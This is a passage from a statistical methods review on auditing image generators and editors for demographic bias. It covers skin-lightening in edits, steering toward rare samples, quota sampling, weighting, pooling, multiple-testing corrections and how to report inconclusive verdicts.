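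BiasPainter avoids the problem of scarce images, but its scores mostly measure which groups a model associates with a word, as the emotion prompts used by Wei and colleagues did, rather than how the model depicts those groups. To learn how a model depicts old Black women, an auditor would have to separate the results by the person in the original photograph, and BiasPainter has only three photographs of them. A low score can also mean that the model barely edits the photographs, since a model that returned every one unchanged would score zero.

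### Later editing audits

*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. It scores how well the model carried out the instruction separately from how much it changed the person, and it reports the results by the race of the person in the original. The study used 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven races, two sexes and six age groups. Three editing models applied 20 prompts to each portrait, and two vision-language models scored the resulting 5,040 edits.

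The editors lightened skin in 62–71% of edits. The rate was 72–75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for white people. Edits changed the apparent race of 14% of Indian people and 1% of white people.

There are 720 edits for each race, but only 12 portraits, so the effective sample size is much smaller than 720. If the outcomes for edits of one portrait have a correlation of 0.2, the 60 edits per portrait reduce it to

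720 / (1 + 59 × 0.2) ≈ 56.

The margin of error for the difference between Black and white people is then about 17 percentage points, instead of about 5. A gap of nearly 30 points is still clear, but it is harder to interpret because a pale face has less room to get lighter. The two models that scored the edits may also have exaggerated the lightening. When people rated 500 of the same images, their ratings also differed significantly between races, but showed an average shift toward lighter skin only about a third as large. Seo and colleagues describe their rates as diagnostic evidence rather than estimates of how common the problem is.

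They also tested a remedy on the editor that changed people most, adding a description of the person's visible features, such as skin tone, nose and hair. This greatly reduced unwanted changes of race for Black and Indian people and made almost no difference for white people. But the editor then carried out the requested edits less fully.

*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026), a much larger audit, shows that more edits don't make up for including few people. It evaluated about a million images of celebrities. Six editing models each made four changes in a row to hair, hats, glasses or the direction of the head. The models made about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions, such as recolouring hair when told to restyle it. Almost all the models made more unrequested changes to old people and to dark-skinned men, although most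 carried out the requested edits about equally well for men and women and for light and dark skin.

In one of the two photograph collections, the old group consists of 41 pictures of eight people, all aged 50 to 60, so the results for that group may not apply to old people in general. The other collection has 116 old people and is a better basis for a general claim. Facial hair may also explain some of the difference between men and women, since beards and moustaches give an editor more to alter. When asked to add side whiskers, several editors added a moustache as well.

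### Why edits need not match generated images

An editing audit measures P(Y=y | the photograph shows a member of g, edit prompt), the probability that an image has feature y after the model edits a real photograph of someone in group g. The photograph supplies the wrinkles, the expression, the lighting and often the clothes. A model could preserve all of these and still draw a miserable old woman in a shabby room when generating an image without a photograph. The photographs also come from celebrity and research collections, so they don't resemble what a generator would produce without one.

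Evidence from related models suggests that how often a model shows a group may not predict how it edits images of people. In Wei and colleagues' audit, Black people appeared in Qwen-Image's neutral images at a rate above their share of the world's population. Yet Qwen-Image-Edit, one of the editors that Seo and colleagues tested, lightened skin in at least 62% of its edits. The comparison is rough because the two audits used different versions and different measures.

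Editing audits provide direct evidence about photo editors, which matters to anyone who uses one on their own portrait. They also let auditors compare groups under the same prompts, which is rarely possible with generation. They can suggest what to look for in a generator's default depiction of a rare group. If an editor lightens the skin of every Black person in the photos it edits, for example, an auditor has a reason to measure skin tone in any Black faces the generator produces.

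### Steering the generator toward unusual images

A third approach changes the sampling itself. Generators favour probable images, and several methods push them toward improbable ones, which the researchers call "minority samples". In this literature the word has a statistical meaning. Um and Ye (2024), in *Minority-Focused Text-to-Image Generation via Prompt Optimization*, define a minority sample as a realistic image z whose probability density under the model, given the prompt C, is below a small threshold ε:

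p(z | C) < ε.

*Don't Play Favorites* (Um, Lee and Ye, 2023) introduced a way to measure how unusual an image is. The method adds noise to the image, has the model estimate the original in one step, and measures how far the estimate is from the original. The best estimate is an average of all the images that could have produced the noisy one, so common features replace rare ones and the estimate of an unusual image differs greatly from the original. The measure does not refer to any social group. In a collection of celebrity photographs, the pictures with high scores included people wearing glasses or hats.

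Their first method needed a separate classifier to predict this score during generation. Um and Ye (2024) removed the classifier in *Self-Guided Generation of Minority Samples Using Diffusion Models*. During generation, the model estimates the finished image, adds noise to that estimate and reconstructs it. It then steers the sampling to increase the difference between the estimate and the reconstruction. The text-to-image version adds an artificial word to the end of the prompt and keeps adjusting that word's numerical representation toward the same goal, without changing the user's own words.

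The text-to-image version makes pictures look more unusual. In a study with 23 participants, the average uniqueness rating rose from 2.6 to 4.3 out of 5, while the quality rating barely changed. Um and Ye also show examples in which "man" no longer produces someone young and "woman" no longer produces someone white. They present this as a side effect and do not count how often it happens.

An improbable image does not necessarily show a member of a rare group. An image of a young white man in a strange hat may be less probable than a plain portrait of an old Black woman. *RAIGen* (2026), which looks for attributes that a generator has learned but seldom shows, tested the 2023 method on a prompt about a profession and found that it more than doubled the presence of animals in the images, to 0.382. Animals are rare in pictures of people at work, but generating more of them does not help an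 audit for age or race.

Rarity also depends on which probabilities the method uses. *Beyond Generative Priors* (Park and Um, 2026) points out that earlier methods find images that are rare only for a particular training set, such as a dog on a white background. Its own method uses a separate image model to aim for things that are rare in the world, such as stealth aircraft. This could make matters worse for an audit, because old people are common in the world but rare in the generator's output, and a method that looks for real-world rarity would do little to steer the generator towards them.

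Even when steering produces members of a rare group, the images no longer reflect how the generator normally behaves. Suppose 20 of every 100 old people in a generator's ordinary output wear hats. If steering makes an image with a hat five times as likely, the ratio of hats to no hats goes from 20:80 to 100:80, and 56% of the old people will wear hats. The method selects for unusual features, which are often what an audit of depiction measures. An auditor who knew how much the steering had raised each image's chances could correct for it with weights, but these methods are designed to produce good unusual pictures, not known probabilities. *Boost-and-Skip* (2025), which presents a simpler method of the same kind, discusses the argument that a sampler need not follow its intended probabilities at every step if the results are good.

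Um and Ye's methods need access to the generator's internal calculations, so an outside auditor can use them on downloadable models but not on GPT Image or Gemini. The text-to-image version is also slower, taking about 6.2 seconds per image compared with 1.1 seconds for ordinary sampling. In the time it takes to steer 1,000 images, an auditor could generate more than 5,000 ordinary ones and use them all as evidence of what the generator does by default.

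## Sampling to a quota, weighting, pooling and reporting "inconclusive"

Naming a group, editing photographs and steering the generator may all produce images that differ from the generator's ordinary output. To study how the generator depicts a group by default, an auditor can keep the neutral prompts and change when to stop generating, which prompts to use most, or how to analyse the results.

### Generating until enough images appear

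Most auditors fix the total number of images in advance, so the number that show the group varies by chance. In quota sampling, the auditor chooses a number k, generates images one at a time and stops at the kth image that shows the group, so the total varies by chance instead. Statisticians call this inverse binomial sampling. Mendo and Hernando (2010), in *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling*, credit its first discussion to Haldane in 1945.

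If the group's share is p, filling a quota of k takes k/p images on average. For 194 images of Black people from GPT Image 1.5, that is about 8,200, the same size as a fixed sample expected to contain 194. But a fixed sample of 8,200 would usually contain between 167 and 221 Black people, so the auditor could end up short. With a quota, the auditor always gets 194, and the total usually falls between 7,000 and 9,300.

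The unbiased estimate of the group's share is

(k − 1) / (N − 1),

where N is the total number of images generated. The more obvious k/N is too high because the sample always ends with an image of the group. For a rare group, the excess is about 11% of the true share when k is 10 and 0.5% when k is 194.

The quota also determines how precise the estimate is relative to the true share. For a quota k of at least 3, the mean squared error is less than p²/(k − 2), however small the true share p is. The typical error is therefore at most about 35% of the share with a quota of ten and 7% with a quota of 194. Mendo and Hernando also calculate the best guarantee that any estimate from such a sample can give. With ten images of the group, an auditor can be 95% confident that the estimate is within a factor of 1.88 of the true share. With 17, the auditor can be 90% confident that it is within a factor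 of 1.5.

*Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods* (Wu and Kawai, 2025) distinguishes this relative precision from absolute precision, which is measured here in percentage points. An error of half a point hardly matters for a group with a 40% share, but it is larger than the share of Asian people in GPT Image's output.

The k images are also a fair sample of how the group looks, because the decision to stop depends only on who appears. They are no longer a fair sample if the auditor stops when the difference in smiling rates becomes significant. An auditor who tests for a difference after every 20 images of the group, up to 200, has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding one significant at the 5% level in at least one of the ten tests, even if no difference exists.

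Quota sampling fails when p is close to zero, because the expected number of images needed, k/p, grows without limit. If the generator never shows the group, sampling never ends. The auditor therefore needs to set a budget in advance. At GPT Image 1.5's medium quality, 20,000 images cost $680. A group with a share of at least 1.1% would fill a quota of 194 within that budget about 95% of the time. If the quota is still unfilled at 20,000 images, the auditor stops and reports how many showed the group. If none did, the upper limit on the group's share is about 0.015%.

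*Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019) gives a stopping rule for a chosen relative error β and error probability δ. The auditor continues until the number of images of the group exceeds

(1 + β) ln(2/δ) / [(1 + β) ln(1 + β) − β].

An auditor needs 236 images of the group, whatever its share, to be at least 95% confident that the estimated share is within 20% of the true share. For a 50% margin, 52 are enough. The truncated version also accepts an estimate within a chosen number of percentage points of the true share, so sampling can end even when the group is extremely rare.

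Classifier errors can fill a quota with the wrong people. If a classifier mislabels 1% of other people as members of a group, it will label 194 faces as members after about 19,400 images, even if the generator never shows the group. A person should confirm each labelled face before it counts towards the quota.

### Drawing more from the prompts that show the group

An audit with several neutral prompts can use some of them more than others. Suppose that 90% of the prompts in an audit's intended mix show a group 0.5% of the time, and the other 10% show it 10% of the time. The group's overall share is

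0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.45%,

so 1,000 images in the intended mix would include about 14.5 of the group. If the auditor takes 500 images from each set of prompts instead, the expected number rises to 2.5 + 50 = 52.5.

Those 52.5 images no longer reflect the intended mix, so the auditor has to weight them. The first set should supply 90% of the images but supplied 50%, so each of its images gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Each image from the second set gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted images that would give the same precision, is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

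(2.5 × 1.8 + 50 × 0.2)² / (2.5 × 1.8² + 50 × 0.2²) = 210.25 / 10.1 ≈ 21.

The gain is much smaller than you would expect from the raw count because the 2.5 images from the first set carry 31% of the total weight. The next table shows other ways to divide the 1,000 images.

| Images from prompts that rarely show the group | Images from prompts that often show it | Expected images of the group | Effective sample size |
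|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 670 | 330 | 36 | 23 |
| 500 | 500 | 52.5 | 21 |
| 100 | 900 | 90.5 | 5 |

The second row is close to the best possible split. It would let an auditor reach an effective sample size of 194 with about 8,400 images instead of 13,400. The last row yields the most images of the group but the least information, because about half an image has to represent everyone from the first set of prompts.

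An auditor could also use only the tenth of the prompts that often show the group, which would produce about 100 images of it. But the audit would then measure only how the group looks under those prompts.

Weighting requires a defensible mix of prompts. If the audit is meant to describe what users see, the weights should reflect how often users type each kind of prompt, which outside auditors rarely know. Weighting also can't help an auditor who studies only the prompt "a person", because there is no second prompt to draw from.

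### Borrowing information from related groups

Partial pooling, which Briscoe and colleagues proposed for small groups, makes estimates for small cells more stable without merging the cells. It moves each cell's estimate towards a value based on other cells, and moves it furthest for the cells with the fewest images.

In one simple version, called empirical Bayes, the weight on a cell's own data is

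τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where τ² is the variance of the true rates between cells and σ² is the sampling variance of this cell's rate. Suppose true smiling rates vary between cells with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and about half of the people smile. A cell with six images gets 19% of its estimate from its own data and the rest from the overall average. A cell with 194 images gets 89% from its own data.

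Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, developed a version that uses the attributes the cells share. Write Z_a for the observed rate in cell a, μ_a for the true rate and ε_a for the sampling error. The model is

Z_a = μ_a + ε_a, with μ_a = θ₀ + θ · φ^a.

Here φ^a is a list of numbers that describes the cell. It can contain a one or a zero for "old", for "female", for "Black" and for the exact combination "old Black woman". The coefficients θ give the amount that each entry adds to the baseline θ₀. The method chooses the values that minimise

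Σ_a (1/σ_a²) (θ₀ + θ · φ^a − Z_a)² + λ Σ_j |θ_j|.

The first sum measures how far the model's estimates are from the observed rates, with less weight on cells whose rates are uncertain. The second sum penalizes the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. When λ is zero, the model reproduces the observed rates, and when λ is very large, every cell gets the same estimate. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by hiding part of the data and checking which value best predicts it.

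Herlihy and colleagues tested the method on hospital records of diabetes patients. They drew samples of 5,000 admissions from a set of 73,988 and divided each sample into 32 groups by race, age and sex. Eight of the groups had fewer than ten patients. The pooled estimates were much closer than separate estimates to the rates in the full set, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Empirical Bayes was about as accurate, but they know of no standard way to calculate confidence intervals for it.

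The penalty can also remove a real intersectional effect. Suppose a generator shows 10% of young white people, 10% of young Black people and 20% of old white people looking sad, and the auditor has many images of all three groups. If the effects of age and race add, 20% of old Black people should look sad, but suppose the true rate is 60%. Only the coefficient for the exact combination can represent the extra 40 points, and the penalty reduces it by λσ_a²/2, or to zero if it is smaller than that. The table assumes that λ is 40 and that σ_a² is 0.125 divided by the number of images.

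| Images of old Black people | Looking sad | Observed rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 20% |
| 50 | 30 | 60% | 55% |
| 500 | 300 | 60% | 59.5% |

With five images, the effect disappears completely. The method is more accurate on average because an extreme rate is mostly noise in most small cells, so reducing it brings the estimate closer to the truth. But an audit of intersectional bias is meant to find the small cells where the extreme rate is real, and the method can hide them.

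The method can even estimate a rate for an empty cell. For the old Black women missing from Wei and colleagues' neutral images, it could predict a rate of sad faces from its results for old people, women and Black people. The prediction would depend entirely on the assumption that the effects of age, gender and race add, so the auditor should label it as a prediction and give the count of zero beside it.

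Herlihy and colleagues also tested whether the effects of race and sex on speech-recognition errors are additive, using 4,282 recordings from 105 speakers. When they treated the recordings as independent, race and sex together had an effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. When they first averaged each speaker's recordings, the data no longer supported that extra effect. They concluded that they had evidence only for additive effects, but warned that an interaction might still exist. The same caution applies to audits that use thousands of images from a few dozen prompts.

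### Choosing who carries the burden of proof

When a group has few images, the verdict can depend on what the auditor assumes before seeing them. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) compares two starting assumptions. It defines a model as fair if its performance m(G) reaches a minimum c for every group G. The optimist assumes the model is fair until the data show otherwise, while the pessimist starts by assuming it is unfair.

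With n_G observations of a group, the standard error is SE = √(m(G)(1 − m(G))/n_G). The optimist rejects fairness if, for any group,

m(G) + 1.64 × SE < c.

The pessimist accepts fairness only if, for every group,

m(G) − 1.64 × SE > c.

Suppose an auditor requires at least 80% of a group's faces to be free of visible distortion, and three of six have none. The standard error is 20 percentage points. The optimist passes the generator because the upper limit is 83%, while the pessimist fails it because the lower limit is 17%.

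The formulas are unreliable for groups this small. In one of the 18 datasets that Himmelreich and colleagues analysed, a group with a single member got a lower limit of −10.6%. Six flawless faces would pass even a test based on the lower limit, because the standard error of a unanimous result is zero. With an exact calculation, a group needs at least 14 flawless faces to pass at 80%.

Himmelreich and colleagues also set conditions for fairness tests. One, called minimal justice, is that the standard should not be lower for disadvantaged groups. They criticise an earlier method by Kearns and colleagues that multiplies each group's gap by its share of the data. If the maximum permitted result is 0.01, a model can never fail the test for a group that makes up less than 1% of the data, however badly it treats that group.

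Another condition is that the test should not reward providers for avoiding data. The optimist's test can reward them, because a provider with few images of a group is unlikely to fail. When Himmelreich and colleagues added data in their experiments, the optimist's score usually rose, but they also trained the models on that data, which could have improved the models. Images generated for an audit don't improve the generator, so providers still have an incentive to generate few of them.

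An auditor can also use the two tests together, reporting a failure if the optimist's test rejects fairness and a pass if the pessimist's test accepts it. If neither happens, the result is inconclusive. The same procedure works for a difference between groups if the auditor replaces the minimum c with the largest acceptable gap.

### Testing many groups at once

An auditor who tests 24 cells at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if the generator treats every cell alike. The Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold to 5%/24, keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it requires more images. With the correction, detecting a rise in smiling from 50% to 60% takes about 381 images of a group instead of 194.

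Himmelreich and colleagues recommend the correction only when group membership is independent, and leave overlapping groups, such as "women" and "Black women", for later work. The guarantee also holds for overlapping groups, but the correction is then stricter than necessary because the tests partly repeat one another.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee and can detect more. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 5%/24, the second with 5%/23 and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest i for which the ith smallest p-value is at most i × 5%/24 and flags that cell and all those before it. When the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the flagged cells are false alarms.

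Suppose the five smallest p-values among 24 cells are 0.001, 0.003, 0.005, 0.008 and 0.02, and the others are above 0.05. The Bonferroni and Holm methods each flag one cell, and Benjamini–Hochberg flags four. The longer list is useful for deciding where to generate more images. An auditor who plans to accuse a company of demeaning a particular group should use Bonferroni or Holm, or test that group again on new images.

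The pessimist's test needs no such correction, because a generator counts as fair only if it passes for every group. A generator that treats even one group unfairly is therefore unlikely to be wrongly declared fair. But a fair generator can easily fail too. If it has an 80% chance of passing for each of 24 groups, and the results are independent, its chance of passing for all of them is only 0.5%.

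### A learned substitute for repeated generation

If the main obstacle is the computation needed to generate images, a model that needs less might predict the results. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tried this for gender. It studied how the gender balance of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images changes with guidance, the setting that controls how strongly the prompt shapes the picture. Measuring this directly requires a full set of images for each guidance value.

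They used three prompts, for a lawyer, a librarian and a scientist, and generated images from 1,000 seeds at each of six guidance settings. After each of the generator's 50 steps, software scored how masculine the unfinished image looked, from 0 to 1. They then trained a small neural network on 800 of the seeds to predict how this score changes from step to step. Given a starting score and a guidance setting, the network predicts the final score without generating an image. This takes 0.259 seconds per sample, compared with 5.035 seconds for generating and scoring an image.

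To check the network, Rahman and colleagues compared its final scores with those of real images from the other 200 seeds, at eight guidance settings not used in training. They measured the Wasserstein distance, the average amount scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The network passed if this distance was no larger than the 95th percentile of the distances between random resamples of the real scores. It passed in 18 of 24 cases, including all eight for the lawyer. With only 200 real images per case, a pass means only that any error was too small for this test to detect.

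The audit tests whether the average score stays within ten points of an even balance at every guidance setting. The verdict is "supported" if the confidence interval for the gap from an even balance lies entirely within that tolerance, "violated" if it lies entirely outside, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Rahman and colleagues applied this rule to the standard model and to a version with StayFair, a method for making the model's output more balanced.

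| Prompt | Largest gap, standard model | Verdict | Largest gap, with StayFair | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.367 to 0.468 | Violated | 0.162 to 0.263 | Violated |
| Librarian | 0.405 to 0.506 | Violated | 0.338 to 0.439 | Violated |
| Scientist | 0.068 to 0.168 | Inconclusive | 0.041 to 0.142 | Inconclusive |

StayFair reduced the gap for lawyers by about 20 points, but the verdict remained "violated". An audit that reported only the improvement might have left readers thinking the problem was solved.

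These intervals cover the random variation in the network's samples but not the network's errors. The Wasserstein distance is an upper limit on the error in the average score. It was highest for the scientist, at 0.093, which is almost as large as the tolerance. The standard model's gaps for lawyers and librarians are far too large for errors of the measured size to change the verdict.

The margin of error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any score between 0 and 1. For N samples, K guidance settings and an error probability α, the margin is

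√[ln(2K/α) / (2N)].

With 1,000 samples, one setting and 95% confidence, this margin of error is √(3.689/2,000), or 4.3 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that a generator draws mostly male lawyers, but not to measure a group with a 1% share. If ten of 1,000 images show the group, the interval runs from 0% to 5.3%, so the audit can't distinguish a group that almost never appears from one that appears in about one image in twenty.

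Hoeffding's margin is this wide because it allows for the largest variance that a score between 0 and 1 can have. A rare group's share varies much less between samples. The Wilson interval takes this into account and runs from 0.5% to 1.8% for the same ten images. To get a margin of half a percentage point, an auditor would need about 74,000 samples with Hoeffding's formula and about 1,500 with the usual formula. Only the ten images of the group can be used to measure how it is depicted, so Hoeffding's margin for depiction is 43 percentage points.

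Faster sampling still requires real images of the group. For each prompt, Rahman and colleagues trained on 4,800 images, of which about 48 would show a group with a 1% share. A network trained to predict how that group looks could produce a million samples in a few days, but all of them would depend on what it had learned from those 48 images. Generating 6,000 real images per prompt also takes as much time as the network saves over its first 6,300 samples.

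### Setting a tolerance

Rahman and colleagues could reach a verdict because they had set a tolerance of ten points, but most auditors don't set one. Smith and colleagues distinguish "target fairness", which measures the distance from an ideal, from "threshold fairness", which also states how much distance is acceptable. Target fairness was one of the most common approaches in their survey. Many studies that compare image quality between groups implicitly use a gap of zero as the target and ignore uncertainty, so readers can't tell noise from unfairness. Smith and colleagues accept this for exploratory work but want a threshold when someone claims that a generator is fair or fit for release.

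One study in the survey does use a band, and found that only eight of 43 occupations in generated images were within 5% of American workforce figures. A band in percentage points can be too lenient for a rare group. About 5% of American lawyers are Black, so a band of five points either way would accept a generator that never drew a Black lawyer. A relative band, such as half to twice the reference share, would rule out that generator.

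Comparing an estimate with a fixed tolerance is also unreliable if the auditor ignores the estimate's uncertainty. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* tested this on 20 random splits of American data about reoffending. For one small group, a tolerance of ten points signalled unfairness in about half of the splits, while a test that allowed for the group's size gave the same answer in all 20.

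### What to report for each group

An auditor can put all of this into one row per group, showing the number of images, the interval, the label errors, the type of prompt and the verdict. The example below uses the label counts from Balestri's 1,600 GPT Image pictures, but the label corrections, the smiling rates and the last row are invented. The example compares women's smiling rate with men's and every other group's with white people's, with a tolerance of ten percentage points.

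| Group | Prompt type | Images after checking | Label errors found | Share (95% interval) | Gap in smiling (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Neutral | 470 | 4 | 27% to 32% | −4 to +6 points | Supported |
| Black people | Neutral | 36 | 2 | 1.6% to 3.1% | −16 to +16 points | Inconclusive |
| Asian people | Neutral | 4 | 2 | 0.1% to 0.6% | −35 to +35 points | Inconclusive |
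| Middle Eastern people | Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0% to 0.19% | No estimate | Not observed |
| Black people | Explicit | 400 | 0 | Not applicable | +14 to +26 points | Violated |

The two rows for Black people have different verdicts because the first is about default depiction and the second is about requested depiction. If the table omitted the prompt type, a reader might take the result for explicit prompts as evidence about images from neutral prompts.

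The label column should count both people wrongly given the group's label and members of the group whom the classifier missed. A person working at the rate of Wei and colleagues' volunteers could check every face in 1,600 images in about 80 minutes. For a larger audit, the auditor can check every face that received a rare group's label and a random sample of the rest.

The auditor should set the tolerance and list the groups before generating any images. If the report covers 24 groups and must keep the overall chance of error at 5%, each interval should be about 57% wider than the ones shown here.

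A buyer or regulator also has to decide what happens after an inconclusive verdict. If it counts as a pass, a provider can avoid a bad result by generating fewer images. One remedy is to require an estimate of how many more images would settle the question. For Black people, showing equality to within ten points would take about 11,100 neutral images in all. For Middle Eastern people, the auditor can say only that the same test would take at least 140,000 neutral images if their share is below 0.19%.
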